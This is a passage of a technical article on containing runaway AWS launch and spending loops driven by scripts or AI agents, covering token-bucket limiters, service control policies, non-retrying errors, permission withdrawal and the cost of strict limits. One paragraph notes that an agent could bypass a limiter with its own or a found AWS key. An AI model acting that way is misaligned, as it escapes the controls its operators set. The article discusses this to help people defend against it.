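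Some tools include a limiter, but it may be intended only to avoid throttling. Accops' *Azure Rate Limiting (AzureRL)* describes one in the company's HyWorks software, with a default of 600 deletions a minute. Customers can enter a lower number, but entering 0 restores the default instead of blocking calls, so they can't stop the software that way.

None of this works if the loop has another way to reach the cloud. An agent can call EC2 directly if it has its own AWS key, finds one on a machine it controls, or launches a machine that comes with launch permissions. InfoQ reports that attackers took keys from a three-person agency's EC2 machine and ran up $14,000 in charges in one day. The agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month.

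They spent it on AI models through Bedrock, AWS's model service, so a limiter on machine launches wouldn't have helped, even if the keys had been unable to start machines. The loop's identity should have no permission to buy anything except through the limiter. This restriction should also cover enlarging groups of machines and deploying templates, since both can start machines without a direct launch call.

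AWS can enforce part of this outside the customer's software. A company can put each agent in a separate account and apply a service control policy, a rule that restricts what anyone in the account may do. InfoQ recommends policies that deny expensive machine types. Such a policy works even if the limiter fails, but it doesn't limit the number of machines.

### Errors that end the retries

The error a limiter returns also affects whether the loop stops. If it returns RequestLimitExceeded, as EC2 does, the SDK retries the call, and Terraform may keep retrying for about an hour. AWS's SDKs don't retry an access-denied error but return it to the script immediately. To end a loop, a customer's limiter should therefore return an error that the SDKs don't retry, and use throttling errors only when waiting is the right response.

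Withdrawing the loop identity's permission to launch machines is more effective than throttling, because every launch call then fails and the SDK does not retry it. A script with no error handling will crash, while one with an outer loop that catches all errors may keep calling indefinitely without getting any machines.

AWS doesn't document whether a call refused for lack of permission takes a token from the launch bucket. If it does, the loop could keep blocking other people's launches after losing its access. Responders should therefore end the loop's process as well as remove its access.

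Operators should also choose carefully which permissions to remove. If the script normally deletes its own machines, removing its delete permission leaves them running. Denying only the calls that create or enlarge resources avoids this, but it won't stop an Auto Scaling group that the loop has already enlarged, because AWS launches the group's machines under a separate identity.

AWS Budgets can apply such a denial automatically, for example when spending reaches 80% of a monthly budget. But it uses the same delayed data as the budget's alerts, so a fast loop could spend many times the budget before the denial took effect. An alarm on launches could trigger the same denial within minutes. An automatic denial needs stronger evidence than an alert to a person, because a false alarm would cut off a working system.

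### The cost of blocking ordinary work

A strict limiter can block the scaling a business depends on. With B = 10 and r = 2 an hour, a deployment of 20 machines takes five hours. An autoscaler would take more than ten days to add 500 machines for a surge in traffic.

*Multiple service quotas suddenly and drastically reduced*, a forum post by a Google Cloud customer, describes the effect of limits that are suddenly too low. The customer's quota for one type of disk storage fell from 80 terabytes to 250 gigabytes while the projects were using 521 gigabytes. Existing disks evidently stayed in place, but the customer couldn't create new resources or scale some existing ones. The customer hadn't asked for these reductions, but a badly chosen override could have the same result.

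The risk is smaller if the limiter covers only the agent or script that needs it. A production autoscaler can keep its normal permissions, with a resource quota as its upper bound, while an experimental agent works in a separate account under a strict limiter. If the agent runs out of tokens, its task waits until someone approves more, and customers don't notice.

If a workload needs large bursts, raising B is usually safer than raising r. With B = 100 and r = 2 an hour, a deployment of 100 machines can launch immediately, and a loop can launch at most 148 machines in a day. With B = 10 and r = 20 an hour, the same deployment takes four and a half hours, and a loop can launch up to 490 machines in a day.
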